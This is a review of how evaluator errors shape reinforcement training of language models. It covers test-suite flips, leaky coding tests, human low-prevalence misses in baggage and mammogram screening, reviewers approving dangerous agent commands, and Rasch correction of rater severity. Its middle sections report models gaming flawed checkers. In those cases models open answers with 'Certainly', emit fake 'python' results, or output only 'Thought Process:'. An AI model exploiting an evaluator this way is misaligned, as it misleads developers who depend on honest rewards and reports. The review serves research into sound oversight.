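In a large group, the average and standard deviation will be close to these values. A good answer earns H on average, so its expected advantage is (H − q)/σ(p), which equals Jp/σ(p). A bad answer earns F on average, and its expected advantage is (F − q)/σ(p), or −J(1 − p)/σ(p). Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage gap:

gap = J/σ(p).

In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

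dp/dt = −η × [J/σ(p)] × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

- If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is zero, training has no direction, and the model only drifts at random.
- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

In this model, an evaluator that makes many errors but has a positive J leads to the same end state as a perfect one, but more slowly. This holds only if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more bad answers.

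To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight and no drift penalty, and flipped the tests' verdicts at random to create errors at known rates. The starting model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| H | F | J | Problems solved |
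|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Training with a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0 left it almost unchanged. The evidence that all evaluators with a positive J lead to the same end state is much weaker, because accuracy still differed by several points when training stopped, and nobody knows whether the slower runs would have caught up.

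### The most useful threshold depends on the base rate

The strict and lenient evaluators in the worked example have the same J but different values of σ(p). The table gives the advantage gap for all three evaluators at three base rates, assuming large groups.

| Share of bad answers | Strict | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 1.54 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

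When only 5% of answers are bad, the lenient evaluator produces the largest gap. It rejects about 6% of all answers, and about a third of those are bad. Because rejections are so rare, standardising turns each one into a large negative advantage. When 95% of answers are bad, the strict evaluator's approvals are rare, so standardising turns each one into a large positive advantage. The most useful threshold is therefore strict for a model that usually fails and lenient for one that usually succeeds. The earlier case for raising the threshold as a model improves was based on quality that varies by degree, whereas here every answer is either good or bad.

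Real groups are small, however, and the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same verdict. With 95% bad answers and groups of eight, the strict evaluator rejects the whole group 62% of the time, compared with 10% for the neutral one. If we average the advantages over all possible groups of eight, the strict evaluator's gap falls from 1.54 to 0.88, while the neutral evaluator's falls only from 1.26 to 1.10 and is now larger. The best threshold at this base rate drops from about 1.7 in very large groups to about 1.0 in groups of eight, which is only slightly stricter than the neutral 0.75. A developer who wants to benefit from strict verdicts on hard problems therefore needs larger groups.

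Even a perfect evaluator provides little training signal if the model almost never succeeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters that solved 0.08% of school mathematics problems under one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and only about 40 of 6,400 groups would carry any signal. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal.

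Base rates may also explain why, with J at 0.3, the model in Rad and colleagues' experiment learned more from tests that made only false rejections (16.0%) than from tests that made only false approvals (14.6%). The starting model got about 87% of its answers wrong. If every prompt had that base rate, the gap in large groups would be 1.56 with false rejections and 0.68 with false approvals. In groups of eight, the gaps would be 0.75 and 0.60, a modest difference in the same direction as the experiment's result.

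Late in training, when few bad answers remain, false rejections should do more harm than false approvals. In the theory, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false rejections, but only to 1/t if there are some. Rad and colleagues cite this result to support their finding that false approvals do more harm, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

Base rates are probably not the whole explanation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after training with accurate verdicts. Adding 10% false rejections lowered this to 47.8, and adding 10% false approvals lowered it to 46.8. J is 0.9 in both cases, so the formula would predict equal drops if about half of the training answers were bad.

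### A grid of random error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most optimistic results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems in groups of 16 and evaluated it on 90 others. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share passed. An answer without a properly marked code block scored −0.25.

The main experiment reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. With no errors, the average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing 20% of groups lowered it to 0.884, 30% to 0.870 and 40% to 0.806. Moderate error rates therefore lowered the score only slightly, though with only 3 to 6 runs at each rate, the true drop at 20% could be almost three points.

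Reversing the results for a whole group is an unusually mild error. It turns every advantage into its exact opposite, so if a share e of groups is reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. Within each group, the ranking of answers is either correct or exactly backwards. Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing 10% of individual answers or 10% of individual test results, which scrambled the rankings within groups. The best scores were 0.864 and 0.854 respectively, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed. J is 0.8 in all three cases, so the error rate alone does not determine how much the model learns.

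A further experiment varied the two kinds of error separately. For each group, one random decision determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. The table gives each run's best score.

| False rejections | 5% false approvals | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
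| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The design of this grid makes it impossible to tell which kind of error is worse. If only one of the two decisions applies, whichever it is, all tested programs in the group earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to compare. Swapping the two error rates therefore has practically no effect on what the model can learn about correctness. Cells with the rates swapped should differ only by chance, and the largest such difference is 0.026 (0.860 versus 0.886). Differences of that size elsewhere in the grid may also be due to chance.

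The bottom right cell looks like a contradiction of the theory. Half of the groups are subject to each kind of error, J is zero, and yet the model reaches 0.781. Several features of the experiment make this less surprising:

- The model started at 0.487, so the gain to explain is 0.294.
- The penalty for a missing code block stayed accurate throughout. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished an answer. It could raise its score by learning to finish and to mark its code properly, even if the tests taught it nothing about correctness. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this improvement from better programming.
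- The score is the best of more than 20 evaluations during training, which favours lucky moments.
- The figure averages two records that share one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and so says little about how much results vary.

Runs varied widely in the main experiment. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 50% of whole groups, four runs with different seeds had an average best score of 0.599. Late in training, their average was 0.355, below the starting score, with a standard deviation of 0.339. This design is noisier than the grid because every group is either intact or reversed and none is blank, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, one would expect a wide spread from a model that drifts without direction.

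Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. A judge's errors are not random, and the smaller judge's errors lowered the score far more than 30% random errors did, though each result comes from a single run.

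### What a leaky test suite rewards

Real test suites repeat the same mistakes instead of reversing verdicts at random. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied these errors in an experiment with preregistered main analyses, using 250 Python tasks from the same collection that Plesner and colleagues used. Zhang trained one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the original tests, about three per task, and another on a separate set of about 105 tests per task, keeping everything else the same. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, then repeated the design with small models from two other families, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama.

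On 292 tasks that the Qwen model had not trained on, the version trained on the larger suites scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on average. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. But the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger suites did, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model.

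The average also doesn't show what kind of programs earned the extra reward. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger suite or time limits. The share that were actually wrong was about 45% for DeepSeek-Coder and 63% for Llama.

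False approvals were also concentrated in a minority of tasks. Before training the model, Zhang had it write 16 programs for each task and found 77 tasks whose original tests approved programs that the larger suite rejected. During training, 45.9% of the approvals on those tasks were false, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of all false approvals. J can therefore be respectable for the whole collection even when the tests for some tasks barely separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

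The many false approvals did little damage partly because a wrong program and a correct one that both pass in the same group earn the same advantage, so training favours neither. Training does reinforce errors when every approved program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any approval. Yet the share of false approvals did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained models were already writing programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach the models to exploit the tests. Longer runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth, although a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

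It is less clear whether leaky tests harm performance on particular tasks in ways that don't show up in the average. On unfamiliar tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen model trained on the original suites was 1.6 points behind, but the DeepSeek equivalent was 1.4 points ahead. All of these models were small and the tasks short, so the results do not rule out that a larger model with more time would exploit the tests' weaknesses.

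A suite with few tests is a lenient evaluator, so its rejections are better evidence than its approvals, as in the worked example. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on this asymmetry. A correct program must pass the public tests, but passing them does not prove that a program is correct.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

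The main objection to predicting results from J is that J averages over all bad answers. Suppose that correct answers pass with probability 0.90 and most wrong answers with probability 0.10. One wrong pattern, which makes up 1% of the wrong answers, passes with probability 0.95. The overall false approval rate is

F = 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.1085,

so J is 0.79, which looks excellent. Now let the developers filter and retrain repeatedly, starting from a model whose answers are half wrong. Each round multiplies the ratio of the wrong pattern to correct answers by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The ratio starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 after about 85 rounds.

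At first, training appears to work very well, and after four rounds only 1.2% of answers are wrong. But almost all of those wrong answers belong to the pattern that the tests favour, so F has risen to 0.94 and J has fallen to −0.04. From then on, the model gets worse. The wrong pattern makes up about 8% of answers after 40 rounds and half of them after 85. J changes because the mix of answers changes, while the evaluator stays the same. The sign of J still determines the direction of learning at each moment, but a J measured before training is little help in predicting later rounds.

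In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in group-relative training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check exactly, and built specific faults into the checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic false rejections, which depend on some property of the answer, also usually slowed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

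Systematic false approvals were more dangerous. In one experiment, the checker approved any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly kept its correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. In another, the approved word was "python", and the model began to write code-like text followed by made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

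Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of the trigger: how often it appears before training, and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average. Common triggers that accompany bad answers led to collapse. Triggers that accompany good answers, even rare ones, led to an early plateau, because the model's answers were soon approved every time and training no longer pushed it to improve. Rare triggers that accompany bad answers tended to disappear.

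This last finding limits what the 85-round example can predict. Its wrong pattern is rare and always wrong, so in group-relative training it might disappear before it could spread. Filtering favours a pattern equally whether it is rare or common. In Rad and colleagues' model, by contrast, a group-relative update changes an answer's log-odds in proportion to how often the coding model already gives it, so a rare pattern grows slowly at first while the common correct answers gain faster.

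An evaluator that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce worse models. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that approved any answer close enough to the correct one, whether too high or too low. They then halved the range so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The new checker made fewer false approvals at the start, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because it consistently pushed their answers to one side.

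Some systematic errors give the model nothing to exploit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang trained models on wrong answer keys. Earlier work had suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong keys, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers mixed into that data. With truly wrong keys, performance on mathematics benchmarks was 8–10% lower than with correct ones. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. The errors consistently lowered performance without making it collapse, and the loss was much larger than the effect of Zhang's leaky tests.

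Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that the most harmful errors are false approvals that the model can learn to trigger. They cite a language model used as a judge that tended to approve answers with a certain kind of opening. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Human evaluators can also have consistent weaknesses, such as a preference for answers that sound convincing. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

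Egashira and colleagues overcame most of the plateaus by using a perfect checker for one step in ten. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. In the 85-round example, this would reveal the problem after four rounds, when the tests approve 94% of the remaining wrong answers.

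## Screeners looking for rare faults

Unlike a test suite, a human evaluator may judge the same output differently depending on how many good outputs came before it. As training improves a model, its faults become rarer, and an evaluator may read dozens of good outputs between bad ones. Psychologists have long studied the same situation in people who search X-ray images of baggage for weapons, or mammograms for tumours.

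In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. A miss here is a false approval, so F rose from 7% to 30%, which means that the threshold k fell from 1.48 to 0.52.

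An ideal evaluator would have become even more lenient. If the volunteers were neutral at 50% and minded both errors equally, their d′ was about 2.95, and the best-threshold formula gives a fall in k of 1.56. Their k fell by only 0.95, in line with the incomplete adjustment that Landy describes. The threshold probably doesn't explain all the misses, though, because people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare and never look at some of them.

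### How large the shift is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 effects from 29 publications on visual search. Each effect compares people's results when targets appeared in 1–30% of cases (usually 2–5%) with their results when targets appeared in 40–60%. The effects are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

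The criterion shifted by g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). People became less willing to report a target, which makes them more lenient as evaluators. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Because g is measured relative to the spread of results between people, not the noise in one person's impressions, the figure does not mean that k falls by 1.80.

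The shift was larger when the two prevalence levels were further apart. It was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. This feedback added 0.97 to the size of g, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback given only at the end of each block of cases made no detectable difference, but all six estimates for it came from one publication.

In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested 24 professionals with at least a year's experience of checking identity cards. They accepted more fakes when only 10% of the cards were fake than when half were, and they shifted about as much as untrained participants did.

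The average shift of −1.80 may be too large. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues included only published work and could get the necessary data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible effects. But they think real differences between tasks explain most of the pattern. They expect a new study to find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

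### When rare faults make people stricter

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported the opposite effect. They showed people dots one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call ambiguous dots blue. This widening of a category as its members become scarce is called prevalence-induced concept change. An evaluator who responds this way to rare faults starts to reject outputs they would once have approved.

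Feedback largely determines which effect occurs. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task in 2021, people who were told after each answer whether it was correct showed the usual low-prevalence effect, while those without feedback tended to widen the category. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) suggests a reason. When targets are rare, most of the mistakes that feedback reveals are false alarms, so people learn to report fewer targets. Without feedback, they have only their own answers to go on, and a long run of "no" may make them suspect they are missing targets.

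Wolfe tested this with 803 users of an image-labelling app, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of each block of 80 images. With feedback, people were less willing to report melanoma when it was rarer. Without feedback, their criterion was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a slight shift in the other direction that could easily be chance.

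Results from other tasks, most of which Caruso and colleagues review, show how much the task matters:

| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in a cluttered image | More lenient | More lenient, but less so |
| Matching a face to a photograph | More lenient | Mixed results |
| Telling melanomas from moles | More lenient | No reliable shift |
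| Telling cancerous from normal blood cells | More lenient | No reliable shift |
| Spotting road hazards | More lenient | No reliable shift |
| Judging whether a dot is blue | More lenient | Stricter |

Wolfe also found that a threshold can carry over from one set of cases to the next. After a block with feedback, people were more lenient on the following block if the first had contained few melanomas, and stricter if it had contained many. The effect lasted through all 80 images of the second block, and it persisted when the blocks were more than two hours apart. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. If this also holds for people who judge AI outputs, the practice examples a developer trains them on could still influence their thresholds hours later.

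### What a shifting threshold does to training

Suppose an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 knows how common faults are and tries to give as many correct verdicts as possible. The table shows the best threshold for this and its consequences.

| Share of bad outputs | Threshold, k | Correct verdicts | Faults approved, F | Youden's J | Cut in the odds of a fault from one round of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
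| 50% | 0.75 | 77.3% | 23% | 0.55 | 71% |
| 20% | −0.17 | 84.9% | 57% | 0.38 | 40% |
| 5% | −1.21 | 95.2% | 89% | 0.11 | 11% |
| 1% | −2.31 | 99.0% | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

When 5% of outputs are faulty, the evaluator is right 95.2% of the time, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 95.0% of the time. One round of filtering by this evaluator lowers the share of bad outputs only from 5% to 4.5%. An evaluator who stayed at the neutral threshold of 0.75 would lower it to 1.5%, despite being right only 77% of the time. A developer who selects or pays evaluators for accuracy at this stage therefore encourages verdicts from which the model learns very little.

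The problem grows as training proceeds. Suppose half of the model's outputs are bad at the start, and the evaluator moves to the most accurate threshold before each round of filtering. After three rounds, 10.2% of outputs are still bad, compared with 2.5% at a fixed neutral threshold. This evaluator needs seven rounds to reach about 5%. In group-relative training, if 5% of the answers to every prompt are bad, the same evaluator approves every answer in 93% of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

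Concept change would cause a different problem. Suppose the share of bad outputs falls from 50% to 20% while the evaluator's threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The approval rate is 50% before and after, so the developer sees no progress. Filtering still cuts the odds of a fault by 82%, but the evaluator now rejects 40% of the good outputs.

### People who review AI outputs

People who judge AI outputs may respond to rarity as visual searchers do, but this is an inference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, though it offers a theoretical framework rather than an experimental result. A false statement in a fluent answer has no characteristic shape, and finding it can take reasoning or research as well as attention. Many evaluators also never learn whether their verdicts were right, and without that feedback the low-prevalence effect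 is weaker or absent.

The closest evidence about training data comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with human annotators. They missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed more than half when 10% of the cases were targets, and adding more judgments per case did not reduce the miss rate. This is expected under majority voting when each voter is more likely to miss a target than to catch it. In the worked example with 5% faults, a single evaluator approves 89% of faults, and a majority of three independent evaluators would approve 96%.

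Developers of coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, have published more direct figures. These agents often ask the user to approve or reject a command before they run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Users may be approving commands out of habit, as Anthropic suggests, but most commands are probably harmless, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with.

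Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

These results fit the low-prevalence effect but do not establish it. No comparison group saw dangerous commands often, so fatigue could explain the decline equally well. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the figures to support an automated alternative to manual approval.

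It is also unclear how much of the problem was leniency, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If we use ordinary users' 3% rejection rate as an estimate, H is 0.97 and F is 0.864, which gives d′ = 0.78 and J = 0.11. On that rough estimate, the testers were very lenient but also poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. A stricter threshold would then catch more dangerous commands only by blocking many harmless ones.

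Permission requests may partly explain the low sensitivity. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. OpenAI similarly observes that users of its coding agent, Codex, approve commands they do not fully understand, because they lack expertise, are fatigued, or both.

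*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers that found no sign that evaluators are stricter when the potential harm is greater, as they should be. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Respondents who knew of incidents involving agents were no more careful than the rest, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, so the survey cannot show that knowing the risks has no effect. Care in reviewing code also did not carry over to approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

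A recent failure may make people more careful for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that evaluators of a mostly reliable model would soon relax. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct this.

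### Remedies and their costs

Making evaluators stricter without improving their sensitivity catches more faults but also rejects more good outputs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, for example, an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 who raises the threshold from −1.21 to 0.75 catches 39 faults instead of 6, but rejects 215 good outputs instead of 3. That is more than six additional good outputs rejected for each additional fault caught. Only a remedy that improves sensitivity can avoid this trade-off.

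**Rewards.** Paying more for finding rare faults changes the evaluator's payoffs. At 5% faults, an ideal evaluator would return to a threshold of 0.75, and its 215 false rejections, only if the penalty for a false approval were 19 times that for a false rejection. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for any of three targets. When rarer targets earned larger rewards, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Even so, prevalence influenced the search more than reward did. In one earlier study, rewards restored the detection of rare targets, but two others contradicted it.

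Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of tumours when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer tumours than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not change significantly. In a second experiment, falsely telling people that they had both too many misses and too many false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. True information about the medical importance of the task worked better. People who read it missed fewer tumours than people who read neutral facts, with no detectable rise in false alarms, although a modest rise could have gone undetected with only 20 people in each group.

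Another approach is to interrupt normal work with a short burst of cases in which targets are common and people receive feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies in an early series of experiments that helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. But Weatherford and colleagues note that neither bursts of fakes nor warnings about errors have corrected the bias in face matching.

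In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for letters, and mixed 50 planted cases with known targets into 150 real cases. An airport system similarly projects images of fictitious weapons into real bags. The share of real targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment and from 68.0% to 75.6% in another. False alarms did not detectably increase, so the main drawback was the time spent on planted cases, which made up a quarter of the total. However, the letters were easy to tell apart once people looked at them, and false alarms were rare from the start. Faults in AI outputs are often ambiguous, so planting them could lead to more false rejections.

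The improvement also depended on what the planted cases contained. When people searched for two letters and only one appeared in the planted cases, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not lead them to inspect more of the image. By analogy, planting invented citations might help reviewers notice other invented citations but not errors in arithmetic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases in a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity beyond what two readers achieved.

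When most evaluators miss most faults, a majority vote catches even fewer than a single evaluator would, but a rule that rejects an output if anyone objects can help. With three independent evaluators at k = −1.21, this rule catches 30% of faults instead of 11% and rejects 1.0% of good outputs instead of 0.3%. A single evaluator who lowered F by the same amount just by being stricter would reject 2.2% of good outputs. However, the rule triples the work and loses much of its advantage if the evaluators tend to miss the same faults. Becker and colleagues report that experiments with two searchers have had mixed results.

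Anthropic's alternative to manual approval is an AI model that reviews commands and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. How often it rejects harmless actions depends on its design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, rejected 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. A slower second check of everything the filter had flagged reduced the false rejections to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

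## Evaluators who set different thresholds, and trainers who move them

Thresholds also differ from one evaluator to the next. Developers often pool verdicts from many people or several judge models, so the approvals a model learns from reflect a mixture of standards. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve across evaluators, with average k̄ and standard deviation τ. Each evaluator's impression is still the output's quality q plus noise with standard deviation σ. The noise and the differences in threshold vary independently, so their variances add, and an evaluator picked at random approves with probability

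Φ((q − k̄)/√(σ² + τ²)).

This curve is flatter than any single evaluator's. If τ is as large as σ, its slope at the middle is 29% lower. Evaluators with a d′ of 1.5 and an average threshold of 0.75 then produce pooled verdicts that look like those of one evaluator with a d′ of 1.06, and J falls from 0.55 to 0.40. The drop occurs because the evaluators disagree about how good an output has to be, but a developer could conclude that they are poor at telling good outputs from bad. The flatter curve rewards improvement over a wider range, but only if every evaluator is equally likely to judge any output.

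### Leniency that looks like quality

Take the strict and lenient evaluators from the worked example, with thresholds of 1.75 and −0.25. A model writes in a chatty style and a formal style, and half of its outputs in each are bad. The lenient evaluator happens to judge 80% of the chatty outputs, and the strict evaluator judges 80% of the formal ones. The approval rates are then:

| | Chatty | Formal |
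|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 85% | 51% |
| Bad outputs | 49% | 15% |

A bad chatty output is approved almost as often as a good formal one. If the reward is the approval probability and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of good to bad outputs within each style by about 37. It also multiplies the odds of chatty to formal outputs of the same quality by about 29, although neither evaluator prefers chatty writing. A reward model that receives only the text and the verdict cannot attribute the extra approvals to the evaluator, so it attributes them to the style.

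Assigning outputs to evaluators at random would break the link between style and leniency, but developers can't do this with feedback from users, who choose their own topics. Standardising rewards within a group of answers to one prompt removes leniency tied to the prompt's topic, because that leniency raises the reward for every answer equally. It doesn't remove leniency tied to style. When the same evaluator compares two outputs, that evaluator's threshold cancels out.

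### Estimating quality and severity together

Examiners face the same problem when different people mark different essays. Researchers in educational measurement correct for it with Rasch models, which estimate the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each rater at the same time. For approvals, the simplest version is

ln[a/(1 − a)] = q − s,

where a is the probability that the evaluator approves the output, q is the output's quality and s is the evaluator's severity. Severity plays the same role as the threshold k, except that the noise follows the logistic distribution instead of the normal.

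Suppose two evaluators judge the same output. Under the equation, the probability that only the first approves, divided by the probability that only the second approves, is exp(s₂ − s₁), which does not depend on the output's quality. Now suppose they judge a batch and disagree on 50 outputs, of which the lenient evaluator approves 40 and the strict one approves 10. The strict evaluator's severity is then higher by about ln(40/10), or 1.39. The developer can use this difference to correct verdicts that the two evaluators gave separately on other outputs.

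This correction depends on evaluators rating some of the same outputs, though two evaluators with none in common can still be linked if each shares some with a third. *Judging Plans and Facets* compares a full set of 1,152 ratings of Advanced Placement exam essays with a reduced plan of 180, which still connects every examinee, judge and question but gives less precise estimates. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes how these connections can break when raters always work with the same partner. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a guide to Rasch software, comparisons within each connected subset then remain valid, but the overall results become ambiguous. If most pieces of work can have only one rating, *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters also score one common set.

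Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used both kinds of overlap. They recruited 11,143 people to rate 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions about each. Every person rated 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set that ran from supportive speech to calls for genocide, and each new comment went to about four people. For answers on a scale, the model becomes

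ln[P(grade g)/P(grade g − 1)] = q − d − s − t_g,

where d is the difficulty of the question and t_g is the additional difficulty of reaching grade g. Here q measures how hateful a comment is. The estimates of severity had a reliability of 94%, even though each person had rated only 26 comments.

Kennedy and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the ratings from the text and each rater's estimated severity. A reward model could likewise learn from each verdict together with the evaluator's severity, and developers could then set the severity to one fixed value whenever they used the model. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the same family of methods to human evaluations of AI.

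Rasch correction also changes what counts as a reliable group of evaluators. Kennedy and colleagues judge reliability by whether each evaluator applies a consistent standard. Developers often treat agreement between evaluators as a sign of quality, but evaluators who differ in severity should disagree about borderline cases.

The correction can't remove a bias that all evaluators share. If they all approve confident answers more readily, the corrected quality scores will still be too high for those answers. The standard version also assumes that all evaluators are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. It further assumes that each evaluator's severity stays the same across topics and occasions, which is often untrue of language models used as evaluators.

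### Language models as strict and lenient judges

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on the scale that Kennedy and colleagues had built. The models rated 70 reference comments, each already rated by more than 200 people. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater. The study calls this low severity, because it defines "severe" raters as those reluctant to call something hateful. If flagging a comment means rejecting it, the nine models were strict evaluators. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between reluctance to flag and a general index of capability.

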